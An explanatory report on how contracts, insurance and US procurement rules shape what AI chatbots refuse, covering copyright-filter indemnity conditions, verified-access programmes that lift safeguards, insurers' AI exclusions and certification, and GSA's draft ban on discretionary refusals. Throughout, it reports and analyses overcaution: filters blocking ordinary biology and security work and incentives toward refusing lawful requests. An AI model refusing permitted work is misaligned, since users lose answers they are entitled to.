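Customers can check their settings against Microsoft's list, but they have to guess which of OpenAI's features a court would call "relevant". A cautious lawyer would advise leaving all of them on. OpenAI's vaguer wording may therefore lead to more filtering than Microsoft's list, though there are no published data comparing the two groups of customers.

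Neither promise gives customers much reason to keep filters for violence or self-harm, because both cover only intellectual property claims. If a family sued the card company over a conversation about suicide, the indemnity would not cover the claim, whatever settings the company used. OpenAI's ban on bypassing safety measures would still apply, but the consequence of breaking it would be a contract dispute with OpenAI.

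### A company that turns off the filter

Suppose the card company turns off the protected-material filter because it keeps cutting off birthday verses. The assistant later prints most of a copyrighted poem, and the publisher sues. The card company asks Microsoft to defend it and must show that it met every condition. It can't do that with the filter off, so it has to pay its own lawyers and any damages.

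Microsoft's condition concerns how the customer set up the particular product that generated the disputed text, so it wouldn't help to argue that the filter would have missed the poem anyway.

| What the card company did | Does it keep Microsoft's cover? |
|---|---|
| Met all the conditions | Yes, if it also met the other contract terms |
| Turned the protected-material filter off | No |
| Set the filter to annotate the poem | No |
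| Ran the filter asynchronously, and it flagged the poem after the shopper saw it | No |
| Kept the filters on but never tested the assistant | No |
| Turned the filter off only in a separate product | Yes, if the card assistant met the conditions |

Suppose turning the filter off saves the company $20,000 a year in lost sales and complaints, and a lawsuit would cost it $1 million. The company comes out ahead only if the yearly chance of a lawsuit is below 2%. If Microsoft paid for the lawsuit regardless, the company would gain from turning the filter off however likely a lawsuit was. Because the condition keeps the company from passing that risk to Microsoft, the filter stays on and shoppers still see half-finished verses.

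A large customer may be able to renegotiate these published terms, and negotiated contracts are usually private. If a bank's assistant prints a full set of lyrics, an outsider can't tell whether the bank gave up its cover, negotiated an exception, paid for a licence or just has a filter that doesn't work well.

### Fable, Mythos and the cost of broad filters

Customers who need a model to refuse less can sometimes get a different version of it. Claude Mythos, for example, is Fable with some safeguards lifted. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. By the release of version 5.2 on 9 November, Anthropic had expanded the verification programmes through which other organisations can apply for access.

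The filters on Fable have become narrower since June. Anthropic deliberately launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked", according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company feared the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and decided that a crude filter was better than delaying the release by weeks or months. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions went to a weaker model.

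In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that the biology filter learns from, asked experts for comments and retrained the filter. Anthropic's tests showed about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions. People could now ask Fable about their lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. This is the effect of better detection described earlier. However, the 85% fall is hard to interpret without knowing how many ordinary questions the old filter caught.

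The cybersecurity filter changed with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The same announcement also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop came from a new permission to use Fable to find software vulnerabilities. Blocking such a request in July followed Anthropic's rules at the time, so it wasn't a false positive. The announcement doesn't separate the effect of the rule change from the gain in accuracy.

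Anthropic's published scores only roughly measure how much Fable's remaining filters hinder its users. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. This gap could be due to chance, since the standard error was about four points when Anthropic used the same test for version 5.1.

Scores like these can also hide refusals. In most of the tests of Fable 5.1, when a filter intervened, an Opus model finished the task and could still earn the points. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, Fable got zero for any task where a filter intervened. Most of Anthropic's own apps switch to another model automatically when a filter intervenes, but businesses that build on Fable have to set up the switch themselves.

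The filters should matter most in security work, where Anthropic lists scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable. Mythos scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, for example. Customers could judge much better what they gain from approval if they also had Fable's score on the same tasks.

### Who gets fewer refusals

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access to Mythos and to some Opus and Sonnet models:

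| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

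An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its registration details and confirm that it uses security controls such as multi-factor authentication. Red Team Access requires background checks and evidence of real security work, such as a testing firm's recent credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer. It reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

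Even a competent security firm may not qualify. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October 2026, explains that the company is more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access. Both concerns are about where the model's abilities might end up.

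Approved customers accept closer supervision in return. They normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access. A security firm needs separate approval to use the looser version for client work, and under the managed-service option its clients may receive a finished report but may not prompt the model. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that let clients prompt it. The extra permission therefore usually covers only the approved business, although restrictions can also apply to end users.

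Approval also doesn't remove every block. In a letter that a customer posted online, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would continue to block ransomware development regardless of a customer's status. Anthropic admits that over-refusals, which here means blocks on work that the approval covers, still happen at every level. It offered a form that verified customers can use to contest these blocks, but Anthropic decides the outcome.

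Life scientists have a separate programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It loosens only the biology safeguards. Approval for cybersecurity leaves those safeguards in place, so a researcher who works in both fields would need to apply twice.

Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI also offers a "less restricted version" of its services to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Its *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research must fit their institution's mission. A chemistry student working alone would struggle to meet those requirements, even for a harmless project.

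Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a cybersecurity model, to vetted users. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, describes Anthropic's programme as similar. Neither account measures how much less the OpenAI models refuse.

### What customers ask for

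Developers may have created these programmes to reduce their legal risk, to prevent attacks, or both. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's checks with those banks run on their customers, and finds it unclear whether the company wants protection from damages or is worried about safety. The checks would serve either purpose, because a record of who each user is and what work they do would help Anthropic both catch an attacker and argue in court that it had been careful.

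The commercial pressure is easier to see. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1's narrower filters, along with lower prices and new data retention options, as a response to customer feedback. Microsoft also presented its protected-material filter as a response to customers, but those customers feared lawsuits and wanted such material blocked. Companies benefit from saying they listened to customers, so neither statement shows how much the feedback mattered. Anthropic had also improved its detection by then, so it could have narrowed the filters even without complaints.

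The same customer can make both demands. A bank might keep the copyright filter on in the Azure tool that writes its advertisements because its lawyers want Microsoft's indemnity. Its security team might also apply for Defense Access because Claude keeps refusing to analyse malware. Anthropic lets large customers assign that access by role or workspace, so two bank employees could send Claude the same request and only one would get a full answer.

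## What insurers exclude and require

Microsoft's and OpenAI's indemnities don't pay when a chatbot's answer injures someone, so a business sued over an injury will probably turn to its own insurer. Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which covers claims such as those over a customer's fall on a wet floor or a defamatory advertisement. These policies used to not mention AI, and insurers handled a claim over a chatbot like any other. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, says coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Insurers have now started to address AI explicitly. Lyons explains that one AI error can lead to thousands of identical claims at once, and that insurers have few past losses to base prices on.

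### How an insurer could affect refusals

An insurer could ask on its application form which subjects a chatbot refuses to discuss, charge less for a stricter chatbot, or require a filter as a condition of cover. It could test the chatbot while the policy is in force. After an injury, it could refuse to pay if the customer had misdescribed the chatbot's safeguards.

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, provides a precedent for that last step. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication but used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

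There is less evidence of these steps for AI. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, reports that some insurers have raised premiums for applicants that use AI or looked more closely at them. Lathrop GPM, another law firm, tells businesses to check their applications for questions about AI and to strengthen human oversight. Neither firm quotes a question about what a chatbot refuses.

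| Step | Possible effect on refusals | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Application questions | The business restricts its chatbot so that it can give a better answer | Lawyers report questions about AI in general |
| Price | A stricter chatbot costs less to insure | Lawyers report higher premiums, but no discount for refusals |
| Exclusion | The business pays for harm itself and becomes more cautious | Insurers have filed many exclusions |
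| Required controls | The business must block certain answers | One certification linked to insurance requires this |
| Audits | Testers find answers that the chatbot should have refused | The same certification requires tests every three months |
| Claims handling | The insurer doesn't pay if the safeguards were off | No leading court case yet |

### The three ISO forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to attach three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints all three, each only a few lines long.

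In a general liability policy, Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and invasion of privacy. Form CG 40 47 excludes claims "arising out of" generative AI from both coverages, and CG 40 48 excludes them only from Coverage B. The third form, CG 35 08, excludes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI from a separate type of policy that covers harm caused by a business's products or finished work.

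All three define generative AI as any system that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". That clearly includes a shop assistant built on Claude or ChatGPT. A menu of answers that an employee wrote in advance falls outside the definition, because it hasn't learned from data. Other cases are harder to classify, such as Lyons's example of a camera system that wrongly passes a run of defective products. It's debatable whether "pass" counts as a response.

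Nobody has published a count of how many policies carry these forms. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The records cover 49 states and the District of Columbia, an average of about 82 per jurisdiction, and an insurer that files in many states can appear many times. A filing only gives the insurer the option of using the exclusion. AIG, which filed exclusions, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had no plans to use them.

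The headline of Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) therefore goes further than the article's evidence, which is the same count of filings. Two days later, Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) described a report that found that most insurers' policy wording still didn't mention AI. Even Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

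### Berkley's broader exclusion

W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, the managers of employee benefit plans, and professional mistakes that cost a client money.

Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes Berkley's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A credit-scoring program would qualify even if it generated no text. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the exclusion as also applying to the use of AI "by any person or entity", so a business could lose cover because its supplier used AI.

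According to Lathrop GPM, absolute exclusions remove cover for, among other things, statements by chatbots, failure to spot AI content made by others, and inadequate AI policies, training or controls. Under such a policy, a company accused of running a chatbot without a proper filter would therefore have no cover. Installing a better filter wouldn't restore it, because the exclusion also removes cover for claims over the chatbot's statements.

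### One injury under each form

Suppose a hardware shop puts a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether she can mix two of the shop's cleaning products, and the chatbot says yes. She breathes in the fumes at home, spends a week in hospital and sues the shop for $400,000.

| Policy | Would it pay for her injury? |
|---|---|
| General liability with no AI exclusion | Probably |
| General liability with CG 40 47 | Probably not |
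| General liability with CG 40 48 | Probably, because the form leaves bodily injury covered |
| Separate products policy with CG 35 08 | Probably not |
| Professional liability with Berkley's exclusion | No, and such policies usually exclude bodily injury anyway |

The separate products policy matters because ISO's standard wording counts a product's instructions and warnings as part of the product. If the chatbot had falsely called the customer a shoplifter instead, CG 40 48 would exclude coverage for the defamation claim, and CG 35 08 would make no difference.

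The shop could still argue with its insurer. Jones Day notes that courts generally read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover, and it advises businesses to negotiate exceptions for incidental uses of AI. But the insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. The customer may also make a claim unrelated to the chatbot, such as that the bottle lacked a proper warning label. Insurers may have to defend lawsuits that mix AI allegations with others, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*, so the insurer might pay the shop's lawyers even with CG 40 47 attached. Insurance Journal reported in July 2026 that there was no leading case on how courts would interpret the exclusions.

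### What an exclusion does to a chatbot

None of the ISO forms mentions safeguards, so the shop loses cover under CG 40 47 even if its chatbot has filters. Microsoft's indemnity, by contrast, requires the customer to leave the copyright filter on.

An exclusion can still make the shop more cautious, because the shop then bears the whole loss. Suppose insurance would leave it paying only the first $10,000 of a claim. Blocking its chatbot from answering any questions about product safety would cost the shop $5,000 a year in lost sales and cut the yearly chance of a $400,000 claim by two percentage points. The block would save an average of $200 a year in claims if the shop were insured and $8,000 if it weren't, so it is worth its cost only when the claim is excluded.

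The shop would probably add the restriction to its system prompt, which doesn't affect anyone else who uses the same model. It could also replace the chatbot with a menu of prewritten answers, which would fall outside ISO's definition of generative AI. The exclusion gives the shop more reason to switch to a menu than to improve the chatbot, because switching would let it keep its coverage.

The shop won't do either if it doesn't know about the exclusion. Fenwick warns that insurers sometimes narrow cover by revising definitions, and that customers may notice only when they claim. The shop might also buy separate insurance, which would remove much of the pressure to refuse. Testudo, a start-up that planned to sell AI cover through the Lloyd's of London market, designed a policy that covers bodily injury from AI output and requires no "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Independent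 Agent. Its co-founder predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately, which would have helped Testudo's sales, but the report from September 2026 suggests they didn't.

### Cover written for AI

The clearest link between insurance and refusals is AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 and offers insurance for agents that pass. AIUC sent the July 2026 text of AIUC-1 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, along with its *Response to Consultation*.

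Several requirements amount to instructions to refuse. Companies must prevent harmful outputs, including offensive content and "high-risk advice", and one suggested method is to restrict recommendations in sensitive fields. They must also prevent answers outside the agent's purpose, such as political discussion or healthcare advice from an agent built for something else. A named person must approve adding or removing guardrails and any important changes to the system prompt, so a manager couldn't remove a filter without that approval just because customers disliked it.

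AIUC requires outside experts to test for harmful and out-of-scope answers at least every three months, but it sets no minimum score. It mentions a 10% change in test performance only as an example of a change that needs approval.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, obtained both the certificate and the insurance. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, according to *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article on Limebear's own website. The article says the process produces pass and fail rates, but it doesn't give ElevenLabs's results, the score it needed or its insurance limit.

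Certification includes a stage for fixing gaps in guardrails, legal policies and technical systems before the main tests. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from the customer service company Intercom, also describes fixing weaknesses before the certificate is issued, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes AIUC's staff helping companies to close gaps. Some company has therefore probably changed a prompt or filter to pass. However, none of these accounts identifies a specific change, and a company could have changed only its privacy policy at this stage. According to Limebear, the Italian property website Immobiliare.it needed less than two hours of engineering work to set up the tests when it certified a voice agent built on ElevenLabs' platform. That suggests the agent needed little rebuilding, though the figure may leave out work by ElevenLabs.

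AIUC-1 applies to the finished agent, so the company being certified usually can't change the underlying model's weights. Some requirements let the company rely on the model developer's refusals instead. For example, it may "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical weapons. A business that builds on Claude could presumably point to Anthropic's filters without adding its own.

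The security specialist Lenny Zeltser raises other problems in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The company seeking a certificate decides which agent to submit and chooses its own auditor. AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would hurt their business. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that AIUC earns commission on policies from a partner insurer. If so, the founders' reply is weaker because the partner would pay the claims, although AIUC could lose the partnership if there were too many. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has a commercial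 interest in the subject too.

Other insurers focus on how well a model performs. Armilla began selling AI cover through Lloyd's in 2025. The Financial Times described a policy that could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Armilla assesses the model first and may decline to insure it. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has covered promises about AI performance since 2018 and agrees on a threshold for each contract. Neither company uses a standard threshold for refusals.

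The effect of a performance policy on refusals would depend on how it counts them. Suppose a chatbot gets 85 of 100 questions right. If it declines ten of the 15 it would have got wrong, it gets 85 of 90 answers right, or 94%. A policy that leaves refusals out of the calculation would reward the business for those refusals. If refusals count as failures, the score stays at 85% and the business gains nothing from them.

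### Insurance for OpenAI and Anthropic

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged with the broker Aon, but one person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would have paid a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors over pirated books. An Aon executive said the insurance industry didn't have enough capacity to insure companies that build AI models.

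OpenAI had considered self-insurance, or setting money aside for future claims, and had discussed a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. OpenAI said that it had insurance and was evaluating other structures, but didn't have a captive. According to the same report, Anthropic was paying part of its settlement from its own funds. Anthropic later warned investors that "no single insurer" could cover a catastrophe, which suggests that outside insurance remains inadequate for the largest risks.

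A developer that pays its own claims has a strong financial reason to prevent harm, but no insurer checks its work. A captive insurer, owned by the developer it covers, would be unlikely to require refusals that the developer didn't want, unless it bought cover from an outside insurer that insisted on them. Some new AI insurance also excludes developers. Testudo, for example, decided not to insure companies that develop generative AI or customise models to sell.

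No public source documents an insurer changing what a frontier model refuses. An insurer may have asked OpenAI or Anthropic about self-harm or weapons in a private application, and the company may have tightened a filter before renewing its insurance, but no such application, policy condition or test result is public. The lawsuits against OpenAI are much better evidence of outside pressure, because the plaintiffs published their demands and OpenAI announced changes that matched some of them.

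### Can insurers regulate AI?

Some scholars think insurers could do part of a regulator's job. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can collect information about risk, charge careless customers more and require precautions, sometimes more effectively than a government. Kvist, Dattani and Wang (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Underwriting Superintelligence*. They want insurers to support standards and audits for frontier developers, and point to the history of fire and car insurance. All three are founders of AIUC, which would benefit if others adopted their view.

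Cyber insurance is a closer comparison than fire insurance, because hackers adapt and software changes quickly. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined documents that insurers had filed with state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, so a company could not lower its premium by improving its defences. Others adjusted the price for a company's size, industry or answers to security questions.

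Insurers also struggled to learn from attacks which precautions worked. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* and found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, because a plaintiff might obtain the report. AI companies have a similar reason to keep quiet, since the music publishers used Anthropic's records of blocked requests as evidence against it.

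Defenders of cyber insurance can reply that much of this evidence describes a young market. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, insurers raised prices and began to require precautions such as multi-factor authentication. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 97% of organisations with cyber insurance said they had invested in their defences to improve their position with insurers. Sophos sells such defences, and respondents may have exaggerated their efforts, but it is hard to argue from a figure this high that insurers have no influence.

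It is less certain that the required precautions reduce losses. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' security questionnaires with their claims and found that companies that had "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off unnecessary features, were over five times less likely to have a serious incident. Companies that do this are probably careful in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much the hardening helped.

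Cyber insurers seem able to get customers to adopt a precaution once they know what to require. Knowing what to require is harder with refusals. Multi-factor authentication is much the same from one business to another, but a pharmacy's chatbot needs to discuss drug doses and a bakery's doesn't. Developers also replace their models every few months, so an insurer may have little relevant claims data by the time it writes a rule. Insurers were slow to set useful requirements even for cybersecurity, where the precautions were easier to define.

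Insurers that did learn to regulate chatbots might make them refuse too much. An insurer collects the same premium whether or not a chatbot answers a question, but may have to pay for a bad answer, so it has even less reason than the developer to allow the answer. Competition limits how strict an insurer can be, because a business that wants a useful chatbot can find another insurer. Insurance Journal quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, who expects market pressure to make some insurers hesitate over broad exclusions.

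AIUC-1 already leans towards refusal. It requires outside tests for harmful answers, out-of-scope answers and invented facts, but none for over-refusal. An optional control suggests that companies periodically check their input filters for false positives.

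## US civilian procurement rules

Customers have more reason than insurers to object when a chatbot refuses too much, because they lose answers they paid for. The US government is a very large customer, and since 2025 it has been adding rules about AI answers to its purchase contracts. One draft of those rules would have prohibited some refusals.

The rules began with Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump issued on 23 July 2025. The order directs federal agencies, not AI companies, so it affects a developer only if an agency buys its model. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and purchasing, issued memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December to tell agencies how to apply the order.

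### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Vought (2025) quotes two principles from the order. One, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, to prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

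Ideological neutrality means that models must be nonpartisan and must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompted those judgements or can readily see them.

Neither definition mentions refusals, but a model could break the neutrality rule by refusing unevenly. A tester can check for this with a prompt-pair test, which uses two requests that differ only in their politics. Suppose a tester asks for 100 speeches praising Republican senators and 100 praising Democrats, and the model declines 12 of the first group and 4 of the second. The vendor could fix the imbalance by having the model write eight more Republican speeches or decline eight more Democratic ones. A model that declined all 200 would also pass the test, so neutrality doesn't necessarily mean fewer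 refusals.

Vought requires agencies to ask every vendor of a large language model for:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox may be enough

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask the vendor to disclose its system prompts, the types of output its filters restrict, the methods and results of its bias tests, and any changes it made to comply with foreign regulations. A reseller may have to disclose any filters or prompts it added to another company's model. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights.

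Many developers already publish most of the documents on the basic list, so a vendor could meet those requirements without changing its model. Contract terms put more pressure on vendors. Agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

The memo covers new purchases and, where practicable, existing contracts. It doesn't apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there too. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

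### The Energy Department's contract clause

OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to its contracting staff, includes a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. Contractors must pass the clause on to all their subcontractors. For now, the letter exempts management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories.

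The Energy Department's neutrality clause is stricter than OMB's in that a contractor could breach it unintentionally. OMB prohibits developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, whereas the Energy clause prohibits a system from systematically favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. Users can still ask for a particular perspective.

Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and give the government summary results on request. If the government finds material bias, the contractor must fix it at no extra cost, possibly by adjusting the model. A contractor that misses the deadline for fixing a violation may lose payment, get a poor performance record or have its contract terminated.

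The clause also requires advance written notice of material changes to safety policies or content moderation that are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of answers. This applies whether a filter becomes stricter or looser, so an agency might learn in advance that a model will start refusing more of its requests.

None of this prohibits a contractor from refusing requests under its own policies if the refusals are politically even-handed. The department even requires contractors to supply an acceptable use policy. A model that refused too often could still fail the minimum performance standards that the letter tells staff to include when they invite bids.

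### The ban on discretionary refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA) went further in a draft clause it released on 6 March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the clause, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". But GSA wrote that this did not require "retraining of the model or alteration of model weights".

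Suppose a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is deciding where to send inspectors and asks a model which points in the milk supply chain would be easiest to contaminate. The request is lawful, but it looks like one a poisoner would make. A filter as broad as Fable 5's original biology filter might well block it.

| Why the scientist gets no full answer | Would the March draft have prohibited it? |
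|---|---|
| The vendor's filter blocks the question | Yes, if the filter enforces a policy the vendor chose |
| The system prompt rules out questions about food tampering | Yes, for the same reason |
| The vendor suspends the FDA for breaking its usage policy | Probably, because the licence was irrevocable during the contract |
| The vendor routes the question to a weaker model | Unclear if that model answers, though the vendor would have to disclose the routing and its reason |
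| The model learned in training to decline | The vendor would not have to retrain it |
| A law forbids the answer | No, because the vendor has no discretion |
| The model doesn't know the answer | No, because this isn't a refusal based on policy |

GSA didn't define "discretionary policies", so some cases would have led to arguments. A vendor might say it blocks the milk question to avoid being sued if someone uses the answer to poison people. No law requires that filter, so the policy looks discretionary, but the vendor's lawyers might consider it necessary.

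The exception for weights also left some room for dispute. A vendor can sometimes reduce a model's trained refusals by stating in the system prompt that the user is an FDA scientist. GSA could have argued that the vendor had to try this because it doesn't change the weights.

The exception could have encouraged vendors that wanted to keep a refusal to train it into the model instead of using a filter, because they could then tell GSA that removing it would require retraining. A trained refusal affects everyone who uses the same weights, so a rule meant to get the government more answers might have led to more refusals for the public. An agency could discourage this by buying a rival's model.

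GSA's draft would have held the main contractor responsible even when another company owned the AI. A reseller of Claude would have had to promise that Claude wouldn't refuse, even though the reseller couldn't change Anthropic's filters. But the parties could have revised the licence terms, including the ban on refusals, in individual orders. For example, an agency that only wanted help drafting letters could have agreed to keep the vendor's filters in place.

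### Notice, benchmarks and decommissioning costs

GSA wanted to stop vendors from refusing its requests, but it also wanted to know if their safeguards got weaker. Its draft gave contractors seven days to report a change after identifying that it materially increased bias, weakened guardrails affecting lawful use, or made answers less accurate. The notice could come after the change had taken effect. The draft didn't expressly require notice of stricter guardrails, though a filter that blocked useful work might have counted as a drop in performance.

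The government could also test the system at any time with its own benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and it did not have to disclose the questions or methods. Secrecy makes it harder for a vendor to train its model to pass the test without changing how it answers anything else. But a vendor that failed would have had trouble showing that the test was unfair, or even finding out what to fix.

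If the government ended a contract because a vendor had violated the neutrality and truth-seeking principles, the vendor would also owe the reasonable costs of taking the system out of service. The March draft didn't cap these costs. A vendor wouldn't owe them for breaching the ban on refusals, so GSA's most specific financial penalty applied to political bias and inaccuracy. For a forbidden refusal, the government could still have suspended use of the system or relied on its ordinary contract rights.

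### The June revision

GSA published a new draft of its proposed AI contract clause on 17 June 2026. Two law firms compare it with the March version, Jenner & Block in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) and Crowell & Moring in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

| Term | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | When a language model processes government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental use |
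| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes in the contract, using commercially available features |
| Refusals based on the vendor's policies | Prohibited | Prohibition removed |
| Truth-seeking and neutrality | Contractor makes "commercial efforts to ensure" them | Contractor must ensure them |
| Notice of changes to safeguards | Seven days after identifying a weaker guardrail | Seven days after identifying a possible safety concern, or as soon as practicable for unplanned or emergency changes |
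| Benchmarks | Government need not disclose them | Government must explain itself if it acts against a contractor over bias |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped, and owed only if the contractor fails to fix a problem after written notice |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Contractor must maximise use of US-controlled models |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate flow-down clauses for four kinds of supplier |
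| Changes in individual orders | The parties may agree on some | Contracting officer must authorise them in writing |

The new licence wording ended the ban on refusals and may also have protected them. If the government is entitled only to the commercial product's features, a vendor can argue that the filters are part of that product. The FDA scientist would then get the same answer or refusal as a private customer with the same kind of account.

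But the neutrality rule became stricter. Jenner & Block warned that a contractor could no longer excuse a violation by citing an AI provider's commercial practices, and that this mattered for models with built-in content moderation. A filter that blocked criticism of only one party would have been a bigger legal problem in June than in March. The firm also advised contractors to record when models declined questions relevant to government work. Such records would help show how often these refusals happen.

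### Industry's objections and GSA's reasons

Jenner & Block reports that companies criticised the March draft for its breadth, its ban on foreign components, the unlimited licence, and GSA's use of an informal process to make the rule. The firm itself had named the licence and the ban on refusals as two of the most significant practical concerns. GSA dropped the ban on refusals in the next draft, probably in part because of the objections.

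GSA's explanations are general. It said in its June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that it wanted more feedback because the issue was complex. A spokesperson later said that the agency had aimed to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify obligations and improve "commercial workability". GSA had told companies in the spring that it would consider their comments but would not formally respond. GSA may have dropped the ban because vendors persuaded it that refusals were useful, because resellers couldn't comply, or because it wanted to focus on protecting its data.

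The June draft drew more than 75 comments. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reports that Palantir, which sells data software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule and objected to being responsible for how other companies' models behave. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, wrote that contractors that only operate or resell a model generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality".

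Nvidia argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download, would be excluded from federal contracts because contractors could have trouble getting the models' publishers to accept the terms. Those publishers may have no relationship with the government and never see its data. PSC (2026), another contractors' group, welcomed the narrower licence but called the obligations on open-weight developers unworkable.

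### The clause in force

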